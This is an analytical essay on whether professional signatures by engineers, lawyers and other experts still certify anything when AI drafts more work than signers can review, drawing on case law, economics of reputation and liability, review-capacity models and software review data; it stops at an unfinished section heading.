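# Whether a Professional's Signature Still Means Something When AI Produces More Than People Can Review

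## What a professional signature conveys

A professional signature is a name, seal or licence number that a qualified person puts on a piece of work so that other people can rely on it. Engineers seal structural drawings, lawyers sign court filings, auditors sign opinions on company accounts, and expert witnesses sign their reports. The people who act on the work usually cannot check it themselves. A building official has no time to recompute every beam, and a lender cannot count a borrower's stock, so they rely on the signature. For most of the practice's history, the number of people who could draft limited how much anyone could sign. AI systems that draft in minutes remove that limit. Whether a signature is still worth anything depends on what it was worth before, and philosophers, economists and lawyers have given quite different answers to that question.

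An attestation is a statement by a named person or body that something about a piece of work is true, made so that others may rely on it. The signer is the person who puts their name, seal or licence to the work. The relying party is anyone who acts on the work because the signer signed it, even if the two have never met.

Signers attest to very different things in different professions. An engineer's seal carries the engineer's name and licence number. In the United States, engineers may seal only work under their responsible charge, the legal standard of direct control and personal supervision. An engineer who seals a drawing is therefore partly attesting to how it was produced.

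Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a paper in a US federal court certifies it to the best of their knowledge and belief, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" (Richmond, 2025, *Rule 11 Signature Requirement*). Under the 1983 text, which the US Supreme Court applied in *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), the signer also certified having read the paper. The current Rule 11 no longer says this, but the US Tax Court's *Rule 33. Signing of Pleadings* (2023) still does for pleadings. Arguably, any reasonable inquiry includes reading the paper, and hardly anyone would have disputed that in 1991, but the difference in wording starts to matter when one person signs more than they can read.

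An expert witness in England and Wales signs an even narrower statement, declaring which facts are within their own knowledge and that the opinions in the report are their true and complete professional opinions. The expert is promising to be honest and complete, and can keep that promise even if the opinions turn out to be wrong.

### Who signed, and what they vouch for

Authentication establishes who signed a document, and attestation is what that person vouches for by signing. The Tax Court's rule covers them under separate headings, "Signature" and "Effect of Signature", but people often confuse them, especially when they discuss electronic signing. Under the Nebraska Supreme Court's filing rules, a filing that someone authorizes and makes through their own court-approved account, with their name in the signature block, counts as their signature. The account holder is responsible for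 everything filed there unless clear and convincing evidence shows unauthorized use. A Nebraska judge can therefore be fairly sure whose filing it is, but can't tell from the signature whether that person read it, even with better cryptography.

A signature also has to apply to a particular version of the work. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida case, JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes, in which a lawyer told an appeal court that he had found the invented authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected brief. The uncorrected draft was filed anyway, so the check he described had no effect on what the court received.

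In Arbuckle v Tanner, which the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal decided on 12 August 2026, the certification on a transcript was false. A father without a lawyer was appealing a parenting and child-support order. The court's rules required him to file a transcript by a certified court reporter and a certificate of readiness stating that he had ordered one. *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant's appeal after he blames AI* (Mach, 2026) reports that he named a transcription company in the certificate and later filed a transcript. Lynn Connors, a lawyer for the mother, noticed that it was incomplete, and the court gave him a second chance. After he filed again, Connors compared his version with one she had ordered independently and found 39 discrepancies. Her letter to the court, which *Litigant's Misuse Of AI Significantly Contributes To Dismissal Of His Unperfected Appeal* (Gardiner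 Roberts, 2026) quotes, listed testimony that the witness had never given and whole exchanges that his transcript left out. The father's written argument cited this transcript 24 times. Connors then contacted the transcriber whose name, registration number and signature appeared on it. The transcriber had neither prepared nor certified it.

In late July the father admitted that he had used several AI tools. He swore in an affidavit that one of them had copied the certification, without his knowledge, from a genuine transcript on his computer. Only his word supports that explanation, and Justice Robin Gogan did not need to decide whether it was true. She dismissed the appeal, writing that the case was "not about a rogue AI tool". She found that he had known he had not complied with the rules and had carried on, and that his reasons were immaterial. LIANS, the liability insurer of Nova Scotia's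 lawyers, reproduces the central paragraphs of the judgment. In them she called his conduct "non-compliance well disguised as compliance" and observed that the appeal could have proceeded on an inaccurate record if counsel had not been diligent.

Connors uncovered the fraud by getting a second source and contacting the supposed signer. Hopkins rightly notes that nobody caught it by looking harder at the transcript. LIANS concludes that lawyers must now check their opponents' documents as well as their own. That may be sound advice, but needing to do this is a loss, because a transcript is certified so that the other side does not have to buy a second one.

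In Williams v State, an Indiana case from the month before, the transcript by contrast came from the official court reporter, whose duty under the state's rules is to certify that it is correct. *Court Notes Apparent AI-Generated Errors in Court Reporter's Transcript* (2026), published by The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the appeal judges' opinion. The judges found misspelled witness names, typing errors that changed the meaning of testimony, and a closing argument by the State that was attributed to the trial court. From the types of error, they inferred that generative AI may have helped to prepare the transcript. The authentication was in order, but the attestation was poor. Unlike forgery, poor attestation grows with the volume of work a person signs. The rest of this section covers only genuine signatures.

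### Three accounts of what the relying party gets

On the most natural account, a signature gives warrant, meaning a reason to believe the work is sound because a competent person examined it. Philosophers of testimony disagree about what kind of reason this is. On evidential views, which go back at least to David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), another person's word is evidence much as a thermometer reading is. We believe it to the extent that experience has shown reports of that kind to match the facts. Richard Moran objected to this view in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), arguing that we normally trust evidence less if someone deliberately planted it for us to find, yet we rely most on what people deliberately tell us. On his assurance view, a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its being true and offers you that responsibility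 as your reason to believe it. Signing is also deliberate, and looks like a formal version of the same act.

Jennifer Lackey raised the problem of the eavesdropper in *Learning from Words* (2008). Someone who overhears a conversation has received no assurance, yet seems to have as good a reason to believe what was said as the person addressed. Many people who rely on professional signatures are in the same position, such as a family that buys a house twenty years after an engineer sealed the plans. The evidential view seems to fit these cases better. The dispute may matter less here than in philosophy, though, because Moran requires the speaker to be in a position to know as well as to take responsibility. An engineer's sincere acceptance of responsibility does not make a floor more likely to hold if the engineer never opened the file.

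A signature takes almost no effort to produce. Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a signal separates good senders from bad ones only if it is easier for the good ones to send. Signing is equally easy for everyone, so a signature can separate them only if the signer will lose something when the work turns out bad. The standing or licence the signer has at stake is called the reputational bond. In 1981, Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained how this works for sellers in general, who keep quality up as long as the future income from a good name is worth more than the one-off gain from cheating.

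As a rough model, if a check would catch a serious error, skipping it benefits the signer only when c is greater than q × p × B. Here c is what the signer saves by skipping the check, q is the chance that the unchecked item is seriously wrong, p is the chance that someone traces the failure back to the signer, and B is the value of the signer's professional standing. Suppose a hypothetical engineer would save $300 of time, the chance of a serious error is 1 in 100, the chance of being traced is 1 in 2, and her standing is worth $1 million. The expected loss from skipping the check is $5,000, so she checks. If only 1 failure in 100 is ever traced, the expected loss falls to $100 and she has no selfish reason to check.

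Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) added the element of control. It defines a gatekeeper as a private party who can stop misconduct by withholding cooperation, as an engineer can by refusing to seal. Kraakman thought that making gatekeepers liable works only under certain conditions, including that the wrongdoer cannot simply find a more compliant gatekeeper and that the gatekeeper can detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. John Coffee applied similar ideas to auditors, securities lawyers and analysts in *Gatekeepers: The Professions and Corporate Governance* (2006). In theory, a gatekeeper firm will not cheat for one client, because it would risk a reputation built over many years and many clients. Yet Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts even though Enron's fees were a small fraction of Andersen's income. Coffee's explanation was that during the 1990s the threat of lawsuits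 had weakened while the profit from keeping clients happy had grown, which would mean that reputation alone had never been enough to keep gatekeepers honest.

Liability assumption, the signer's acceptance of legal responsibility for harm the work causes, gives less protection than a layperson might expect. A claimant in professional negligence has to show that the signer fell below the standard of a reasonably competent member of the profession and that this caused the loss, so the signer does not generally guarantee a correct result. The signer also does not owe a duty to everyone who relies on the work. In Ultramares v Touche (1931), auditors had certified the accounts of an insolvent rubber importer and supplied 32 copies for the company to show to others. New York's highest court held that a lender who relied on one of them could not sue the auditors for mere negligence, though it could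 still try to prove fraud. In Hedley Byrne v Heller (1963), the House of Lords accepted that someone who takes on responsibility for a statement can owe a duty to a stranger who relies on it. But the claim in that case failed because the bank had given its credit reference "without responsibility". The reference may well have been informative even though the bank was not liable for it.

Rule 11 is a separate regime that uses court sanctions instead of damages. In Business Guides, a company that published trade directories had planted false entries in them to catch copyists. It asked for an emergency order against a competitor, claiming that ten planted entries had turned up in the competitor's directory, and its president signed the application. The trial judge's law clerk spent one hour telephoning the listed businesses and found nothing wrong with nine of the ten entries. The US Supreme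 Court upheld sanctions against the company, which had acted carelessly rather than in bad faith, because whoever signs bears a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". However, the magistrate had recommended no sanction against the company's law firm for that first application, since the firm had been told the matter was urgent and had relied on a sophisticated client. Even a nondelegable duty of inquiry therefore leaves some room to trust other people. Courts later had to consider how much room it leaves when law firms signed debt claims in bulk, as in the Hanna case.

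### One beam, three answers

In ordinary practice, a careful engineer with a licence and insurance provides warrant, bond and liability together, so nobody has to ask which one the relying party was counting on. But the three can be separated even in a single calculation.

A simply supported steel beam spans 6 metres and carries an even load of 10 kilonewtons per metre, safety factors included. Its greatest bending moment is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L the span, so it must resist 10 × 36 / 8 = 45 kilonewton-metres. Suppose the person or AI that prepared the calculation took the span from an old drawing and used 5 metres. The formula then gives 31.25 kilonewton-metres, so a beam that can resist 40 would pass the check despite being too weak for the actual span. An engineer who compares the calculation with the current drawing will see the mistake in a minute or two.

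The engineer might instead seal this calculation in a batch of two hundred without opening it. If the floor then failed, the owner could sue her and the licensing board could discipline her or revoke her licence. But her seal would give the owner no additional reason to think the beam is strong enough.

Suppose instead that she did open it, corrected the span and chose a heavier beam. Many American states bar claims against designers a fixed number of years after the building is finished. Her liability then ends, and if she has also retired, she has little professional standing left to lose, but the beam is still as well checked as it was on the first day. Similarly, courts in England relied on expert witnesses' reports for generations even though the experts were immune from negligence claims by their own clients, until the Supreme Court ended that immunity in Jones v Kaney in 2011.

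Which of the three matters most depends on what the relying party could lose. Money can fully compensate a lender, so a lender may accept a signer who never reviewed the work but can pay damages. People who will stand under a beam need the warrant, because money can't undo an injury.

AI makes it easy for engineers to be liable for work they haven't looked at. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) distinguish where people start and route a task from where responsibility, evidence, review and signoff sit. They argue that AI agents can move the first without moving the second. Their paper offers theory and worked illustrations but no measurements, though the separation it describes is easy to recognise when a machine drafts work that an engineer still signs.

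In the worst outcome of this arrangement, a person becomes what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the automated system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she studied accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, and found that blame tended to settle on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

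Not every signer who gets into trouble over AI output fits that description. The Oregon Court of Appeals fined a lawyer, Bill Ghiorso, $10,000 for a brief with at least 15 invented citations and nine invented quotations, according to Law & Crime's *Court gives attorney record fine for error-filled brief 'fabricated' by AI*. He had delegated the drafting to staff while seriously ill. The judges held that the lawyer who signs certifies the citations, whether an associate or a computer wrote the first draft. Ghiorso had control over the brief and could have looked up 15 cases, but he left the errors uncorrected for seven months after opposing counsel pointed them out. Elish's term fits better where an employer sets a quota that no one could meet while reading everything they sign, or where the signer has no practical power to refuse. Outsiders often find it hard to tell which situation a signer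 is in. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications and found that writers regularly invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

### If one person signs a hundred times more

Suppose an engineer has 1,600 hours a year for review and seals 800 calculations, which allows two hours for each. With AI drafting, she seals 80,000 in the same hours, or one every 72 seconds. The three accounts differ on what her seal then gives a relying party.

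If a signature is valuable because it gives people reason to trust the work, its value should fall as the signer spends less time and attention on each item, and should be nearly nothing once she stops opening the files. This holds unless something other than her own reading finds the errors.

If a signature's value comes from the reputational bond, meaning what the signer stands to lose if the work is bad, the effect of signing far more work is less clear. She has only one licence to lose, and it now backs a hundred times as much work, so she has less at stake on each item. But she may also earn more from signing, which would give her more to lose. The effect depends heavily on p, the probability that someone traces a failure back to her.

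A signature may be valuable because the signer accepts liability. Each of the 80,000 owners then has the same legal claim as each of the 800 had. But if her error rate stays the same, the signer should expect a hundred times as many claims, and unless her insurance and assets also grow, later claimants will win judgments that nobody can pay.

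## How volume reduces what each signature certifies

At two hours each, the engineer's 80,000 calculations need 160,000 hours of review time, and she has 1,600. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, turns this kind of shortage into a constraint on any institution that reviews work:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that need an accountable review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each item needs at the required depth, and C is review capacity, the reviewer time available at that depth in the same period. When V × L exceeds C, the share of the work that reviewers can do properly is C / (V × L), which is 1% for the engineer.

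Reviewers who are short of time can let the queue grow, sign some items unread, or read everything faster. A longer queue delays people but leaves each signature worth as much as before. Skipping and skimming lower the detection rate, d, which is the share of flawed items a review catches. As evidence, Naito cites a 2017 study of patent examiners by Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman. Examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted to certain grades. Frakes and Wasserman found that after these promotions, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

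How far d falls depends on how the reviewer uses her time. Suppose a full review catches 80% of flawed calculations, and the volume quadruples while her hours stay the same. If she fully reviews a random quarter and signs the rest unread, d falls to 20%. She might do better by giving every item a quarter of the time, because a quick look finds easy mistakes, such as the wrong beam span in the earlier example, which took only a minute or two to spot. If every minute of reading has the same chance of finding a flaw she hasn't yet found, d is about 33% with a quarter of the time. But some checks can't be shortened this way. Recomputing a whole frame takes an hour, so she has to skip it if she has less time than that.

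Naito also distinguishes the errors that an institution sees from those it misses. If p is the share of drafts that contain an error, reviewers catch V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d). With 1,000 calculations, p at 10% and d at 80%, the engineer catches 80 flawed calculations and misses 20. With 4,000 calculations and d at 20%, she still catches 80 but misses 320. Anyone who judged her review by the number of errors she caught would notice no change, although she missed sixteen times as many.

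### Why hiring only buys time

Naito's Proposition 1 is about how long an institution has before it reaches this point. Its load, V × L, grows by a compound rate g each year. Its capacity grows linearly, by a fixed fraction a of the starting level each year. At the start it has some slack, s, which is capacity divided by load and is greater than 1. Load then overtakes capacity at a time t that solves

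(1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t)

The left side multiplies every year and the right side only adds, so the left side always wins eventually. Taking logarithms gives

t = [ln s + ln(1 + a × t)] / ln(1 + g)

The slack and the hiring rate appear only inside logarithms, so even large changes to them have modest effects. The load's growth rate is in the denominator, so it matters much more.

His first corollary covers one-off changes. If capacity is otherwise flat, doubling it postpones the breach by ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is 2.6 years at 30% annual growth. An office that starts with twice the reviewers it needs lasts 2.6 years. Doubling its staff on the first day extends that to 5.3 years, and doubling again extends it to 7.9. Each doubling takes twice as many new people as the one before and adds the same 2.6 years. A permanent 95% cut in load would add 11.4 years. Steady hiring also helps,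 but to a limited extent. If the original office adds 15% of its starting capacity every year, it lasts 4.7 years.

Under the second corollary, if capacity stays flat, cutting the load's annual growth from 30% to 15% multiplies the time until load exceeds capacity by about 1.9. If load stops growing, it never exceeds capacity. Naito therefore proposes limiting what enters review and treats extra reviewers as a supplement. Under the third corollary, if capacity also grows at a compound rate, load overtakes it only if load grows faster.

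The proposition depends heavily on the assumption that review capacity grows linearly, which seems right for people who take years to train. Naito also assumes that AI assistance can raise a reviewer's speed by at most some fixed factor. The proposition would not apply if AI tools sped up sound reviewing every year at the same rate as drafting. Whether they can depends on how far a signer may trust an AI checker.

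Naito also acknowledges that the constraint is "an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity". He has not measured C for any institution and has no direct evidence on whether L is rising. The 2.6-year figure follows from assuming 30% growth and is not a forecast for any patent office or engineering firm. The proposition is most useful for distinguishing measures that change the level of the load or capacity from those that change how fast the load grows.

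### What a signature adds

None of this yet gives the value of a signature to the person relying on it. Suppose that a share p of drafts contain a serious flaw, and that the signer catches a share d of those and refuses to sign them. Assume too that she never refuses a sound draft. She then blocks a share pd of all drafts and signs the remaining 1 − pd. Among all drafts, a share p(1 − d) are flawed and get signed anyway. The error rate among signed items is therefore

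p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

For 1,000 drafts, three combinations of p and d give these results:

| | Flawed drafts | Caught | Signed | Signed but flawed | Error rate among signed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak drafts, careful review (p = 10%, d = 80%) | 100 | 80 | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Weak drafts, thin review (p = 10%, d = 20%) | 100 | 20 | 980 | 80 | 8.2% |
| Good drafts, thin review (p = 1%, d = 20%) | 10 | 2 | 998 | 8 | 0.8% |

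Someone who had to rely on one of these sets of signed work should choose the good drafts with thin review, because only 0.8% of them are flawed. But 1% were flawed before anyone signed them, so the signatures added little. Careful review reduced errors in the weak drafts much more, from 10% to 2.2%, though the signed work was still less reliable. The reliability of signed work therefore doesn't show how much information the signature adds.

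Under these assumptions, a reviewer always signs a sound draft and signs a flawed one with probability 1 − d. A signature therefore multiplies the odds that a draft is sound by 1 / (1 − d). With careful review the multiplier is 5, which raises the odds for weak drafts from 9:1 to 45:1. With thin review it is only 1.25. The multiplier does not depend on the drafts' error rate, so a signature after thin review is equally weak evidence for good drafts and for bad ones. Good drafts also leave thin review fewer errors to remove. Real reviewers reject some sound work as well, which makes their signatures even weaker evidence.

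If the engineer whose volume grew a hundredfold fully reviews a random 1% of the calculations and signs the rest unread, her detection rate is 0.8%. With weak drafts, the error rate is 10% before sealing and 9.9% among the calculations she seals.

Those who rely on her work can't tell which calculations she checked, because the seal looks the same on all of them. The few hundred owners whose calculations she did check have better evidence than they realize, but because they don't know this, they have as much reason to discount the seal as everyone else. This estimate covers only the warrant, not the reputational bond or her liability.

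### How far output has outgrown review

The best measurements come from software, where teams keep a record of who reviewed what. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague can comment on and approve before it goes in. Approving one is perhaps the closest programmers come to signing.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and had labelled about 90% of them as created by AI. The number of people reviewing them had grown by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The median change had also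 grown, from 35 lines to 61, so a count of pull requests understates the extra reading.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer, which the researchers call substantive review, fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and approve without commenting, but the downward trend is clear enough.

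For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. The number that received a written comment from a human rose from roughly 39 to roughly 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. Reviewers do not seem to have become lazier, since they were doing more substantive review than before, but the volume of changes grew faster than the amount they reviewed.

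The company filled the gap with AI reviewers, which covered 19% of pull requests before the mandate and 84% by the end. The share of changes that undid an earlier change stayed flat, and in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and slow-emerging problems. The drafts may have been good, the AI reviewers may have caught the errors, or the measures may be too coarse to detect the damage. In either of the first two cases, the code is fine but a human approval adds less to it than it used to.

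The study covered one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and the researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound for other firms.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no trace of AI, about the same as in early 2024. For pull requests with traces of AI, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific accounts produce it. For contributors that the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already lower than other contributors' before AI agents were in use, so the agents can't explain all of the difference.

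*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a human with AI help closed without explicit review. About two thirds came from people who did not own the code they were changing, and these went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. They should arguably get more scrutiny, since people who know a codebase less well presumably make more mistakes in it.

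Some evidence also suggests that AI-written code takes longer to review, which would raise L as well as V. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. A study by He and colleagues at their own company found no increase in rounds, but AI-labelled changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, after controlling for size. Neither result measures reviewer hours, so L may be rising only slightly.

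People do not always sign more work when AI helps them draft more. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They estimated that successive generations of AI tools had raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by a cumulative 40%, 140% and 180%, while releases of finished software rose by only about 30%. They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks later in the process. They also estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that AI can replace very little of the human work, so adding AI effort without adding human effort yields little extra output. On this evidence, much of the extra code never reached the point where someone had to vouch for a finished product. When people limit what they approve in this way, their signatures keep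 their value, and the extra drafts are delayed or never used.

The gain in output may also be much smaller for developers in general. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They inferred from the wording of abstracts when an author had started using a language model, then compared that author's output with that of similar authors who had not. Adoption was associated with 36.2% more papers on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% more on SSRN (social science and law). The study does not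 establish that the models caused the increase, and its data end in June 2024, so it covers much weaker models than researchers have now.

These percentages are one-time gains for the authors who adopted the tools, so using them in Proposition 1 requires care. Naito thinks growth of 10% to 27% a year is plausible while adoption spreads, but says nobody has established it. He also cites a count showing that arXiv received 33.5% more mathematics submissions from January to August 2026 than in the same months of 2025. These submissions add to the load on peer reviewers only if their authors send them to journals.

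Kusumegi and colleagues also found that more complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers with no sign of AI help, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers can no longer treat polished prose as a rough sign of careful work, so they must presumably spend longer on weak papers before they recognise them.

Japan's patent filings are the most dramatic case but also the easiest to misread, because the whole increase came in one month. Applications rose 16.8% in 2025, but the first eleven months were almost exactly level with 2024. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December, against 30,507 in November, according to its *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026). The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

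Examiners in Japan do not take up an application until someone requests examination, which can happen up to three years after filing. Applicants made 19,914 such requests in December, only 6.2% more than a year earlier, and requests for all of 2025 fell slightly. Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office publishes its yearly status report for 2026* also reports no major change in the time to an examiner's first response. The surge may become a heavy load for examiners by 2028, or many of the applicants may never request examination. Easier drafting evidently doesn't raise volume everywhere. *US Patent Applications Plunge After Years Of Growth* (Davis, 2026) reports that US patent applications fell 9% in 2025 to their lowest level since 2019.

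### Where the argument weakens

Naito limits his argument to fields where errors are severe, no mechanical check can settle whether the work is correct, a person or organisation is accountable, and anyone may submit. He excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a hospital's fixed medical staff because the hospital controls the caseload. That is reasonable, but an organisation that can control its volume may still take on more than its reviewers can handle. The software company that He and colleagues studied had no outside submitters. Its own management set the output target, and reviewer numbers did not keep up. Similarly, nobody forces an engineering firm to accept 80,000 calculations, though it may earn a good deal by doing so.

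Naito thinks that people in such fields should count severe errors as well as measure their rate. He imagines a review agency where AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half. Similarly, suppose an engineer moves from careful review of 1,000 weak drafts to light review of 4,000 good ones. The error rate of her signed work falls from 2.2% to 0.8%, but the number of flawed calculations she signs rises from 20 to 32.

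Whether this is worse depends on who is asking. Someone buying a single house should care about the rate. A city might also accept 32 flawed buildings instead of 20 if it gets about four times as many homes, just as people accept that more flights mean more accidents at a given level of safety. The number matters more when one failure harms many people besides those who chose to rely on the work. Naito gives the example of a 2020 paper with data nobody could verify. It led the World Health Organization to pause the hydroxychloroquine part of a major trial of COVID-19 treatments, and the sound papers published that year did not offset the harm.

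The most serious challenge to this argument is that AI drafts may improve faster than volume grows. If the engineer's volume quadruples and her detection rate falls to 20%, the drafts need an error rate of 2.7% or less for her signed work to be as reliable as it was when she carefully reviewed weak drafts. Keeping the number of missed errors at 20 requires an error rate of about 0.6%. AI systems may well reach those levels in some fields, and people who rely on the signed work would then be no worse off than before.

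They would, however, be relying mainly on the drafting system and would need to know its error rate, which the signer can't determine from her own review. If she finds two flaws in 1,000 drafts, it may be that 1% of the drafts were flawed and she caught a fifth of them, leaving eight in the signed work, or that 0.25% were flawed and she caught four fifths, leaving an average of half a flaw. Her record looks the same in both cases unless someone checks a sample thoroughly or plants known errors to see whether she finds them. Finding so few flaws also gives her little encouragement to keep looking.

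## Why a signer stops checking work that is usually right

Even if the engineer has time to read every calculation she seals, she still has to decide whether reading them is worth the effort. If the drafts are nearly always right, she will nearly always seal them unchanged, as she could have done without reading them. She spends time on every reading but benefits only in the rare cases when she finds an error.

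Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied this problem from the employer's side in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). An employer usually can't observe how carefully a reviewer checks, so it has to pay for results. But as the AI improves, the results depend less on the reviewer, and it costs more to make her effort worthwhile. According to a Knowledge at Wharton article that was partly generated by AI and then edited by a person, a rational firm might instead limit or delay its use of AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps its staff more engaged. A firm can also end up relying on the AI alone without deciding to, if it still requires the signature but no longer makes checking worth the reviewer's effort.

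### What it costs to keep someone looking

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a more general version of the result. As before, p is the share of AI drafts that are wrong, but the detection rate now depends on the reviewer. She chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, and each extra bit of effort costs her at least as much as the last. Her detection rate, d(e), rises with effort and reaches 1 at full effort. She corrects the errors she finds, so a finished item is right with probability

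1 − p × (1 − d(e))

If at most 1% of the AI's items are wrong, a reviewer who checks nothing still delivers correct work at least 99% of the time. Careful checking can raise that rate by at most one percentage point, so an employer who pays her for correct items is paying almost entirely for the AI's work.

Theorem 3.1 covers payments that rise in proportion to the number of correct items, such as a fixed fee per correct item. It assumes the reviewer cares only about her average earnings. To keep her effort above a given level, the expected payment per item must be at least K / p, where p is the AI's error rate and K depends on that level. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the minimum payment.

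As an illustration, suppose that d(e) = e, so an effort of 0.8 catches 80% of errors, and that effort costs the reviewer $100 × e² of her time. An effort of 0.8 then costs her $64. She will raise her effort until the next bit of it costs as much as it earns, and with a fee of R per correct item this happens when p × R = 200 × e. For an effort of 0.8, R must be 160 / p:

| AI error rate | Fee per correct item |
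|---|---|
| 10% | $1,600 |
| 1% | $16,000 |
| 0.1% | $160,000 |

The reviewer does the same $64 of work in each row.

Theorem 3.2 extends the result to any rule under which she earns more when more of her items are correct, including spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and payments for agreeing with other reviewers. The minimum now grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. When p falls from 10% to 0.1%, the minimum for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk triples, whereas under proportional pay it rises a hundredfold. But the minimum under these rules still rises without limit as the AI improves, which Yin and colleagues call incentive collapse.

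The proof of Theorem 3.2 requires a single payment rule to sustain effort at every possible error rate. A client who knows the error rate can do better. If p is 0.1%, the client in the illustration could offer about $195,000 for a run of 1,000 items without a single error. That would also keep the reviewer's effort at 0.8, at an average cost of about $160 per item. But the client would have to know p in advance and confirm afterwards that all 1,000 items were right.

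Both theorems also assume that the employer can't fine the reviewer, and fines are much cheaper than fees. At an error rate of 0.1%, a fine of $160,000 for each wrong item gives her the same incentive as a fee of $160,000 for each right one. If she catches 80% of the errors, she would pay an average of $32 per item in fines. Courts and licensing boards can punish professional signers, so incentive collapse doesn't apply to signers directly, though courts and boards can't take more from a signer than she has.

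### One licence, many documents

An engineer can lose her licence only once, however many documents she has signed. The figures below illustrate what follows from this and are not estimates for any profession.

Suppose the licence is worth B to her, and she loses it the first time anyone discovers a serious error in her work. She has N unread documents, each with a chance r of such a discovery. She keeps the licence only if none of them leads to one, which has probability (1 − r)^N. Reading one document removes its risk and raises the probability to (1 − r)^(N − 1). The difference between the two, multiplied by B, is what reading that document is worth to her:

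B × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1)

With B at $1 million and r at 0.1%, this gives:

| Unread documents | Chance of keeping the licence | Value of reading one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | $906 |
| 800 | 45% | $450 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | $7 |

If the signer has 5,000 unread documents, checking one hardly helps her, because she will almost certainly lose her licence over another. If each check costs $300 of her time, checking one more isn't worthwhile when more than about 1,200 are unread.

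Once she has read every other document, though, only the last one threatens her licence, so reading it is worth the full $1,000. She therefore does best by reading everything or nothing. Reading everything is in her interest up to about 3,200 documents. Between 1,200 and 3,200, two equally selfish engineers with the same workload could settle into opposite habits, because one who already reads everything does best to continue, while one who has slipped into reading nothing gains too little from a single check to justify it.

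Better drafts can lower or raise the value of reading a document, depending on how many there are. If r falls to 0.01%, the value of reading one of 100 documents drops from $906 to $99, but the value of reading one of 5,000 rises from $7 to $61, because the signer now has a fair chance of keeping the licence despite the other 4,999. If the drafts keep improving, the value eventually falls towards zero for any number of documents.

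The calculation assumes that errors occur independently, that every document carries the same risk, and that reading a document removes all of that risk. But drafts from one AI system may well share a mistake, so finding it in one draft could alert her to hundreds of others, making that reading more valuable than the formula implies. The calculation also assumes that she loses everything if one error is discovered. Licensing boards often start with a reprimand or a suspension, so she would still have something to lose afterwards.

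If she paid a separate penalty F for every discovered error, reading a document would be worth r × F, however many others she had signed. At r = 0.1%, a $10,000 fine like the one the Oregon court imposed on Ghiorso makes each check worth only $10. The fine would have to be $300,000 to justify a $300 check. An engineer with 5,000 unread documents would then expect five such fines, or $1.5 million, which is more than her licence is worth and perhaps more than she owns. Once the fines exceed what she owns, further errors cost her nothing, so her stake is capped again. Insurance would pay more of the claims, but then the insurer would bear most of the loss.

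### When she is right to stop

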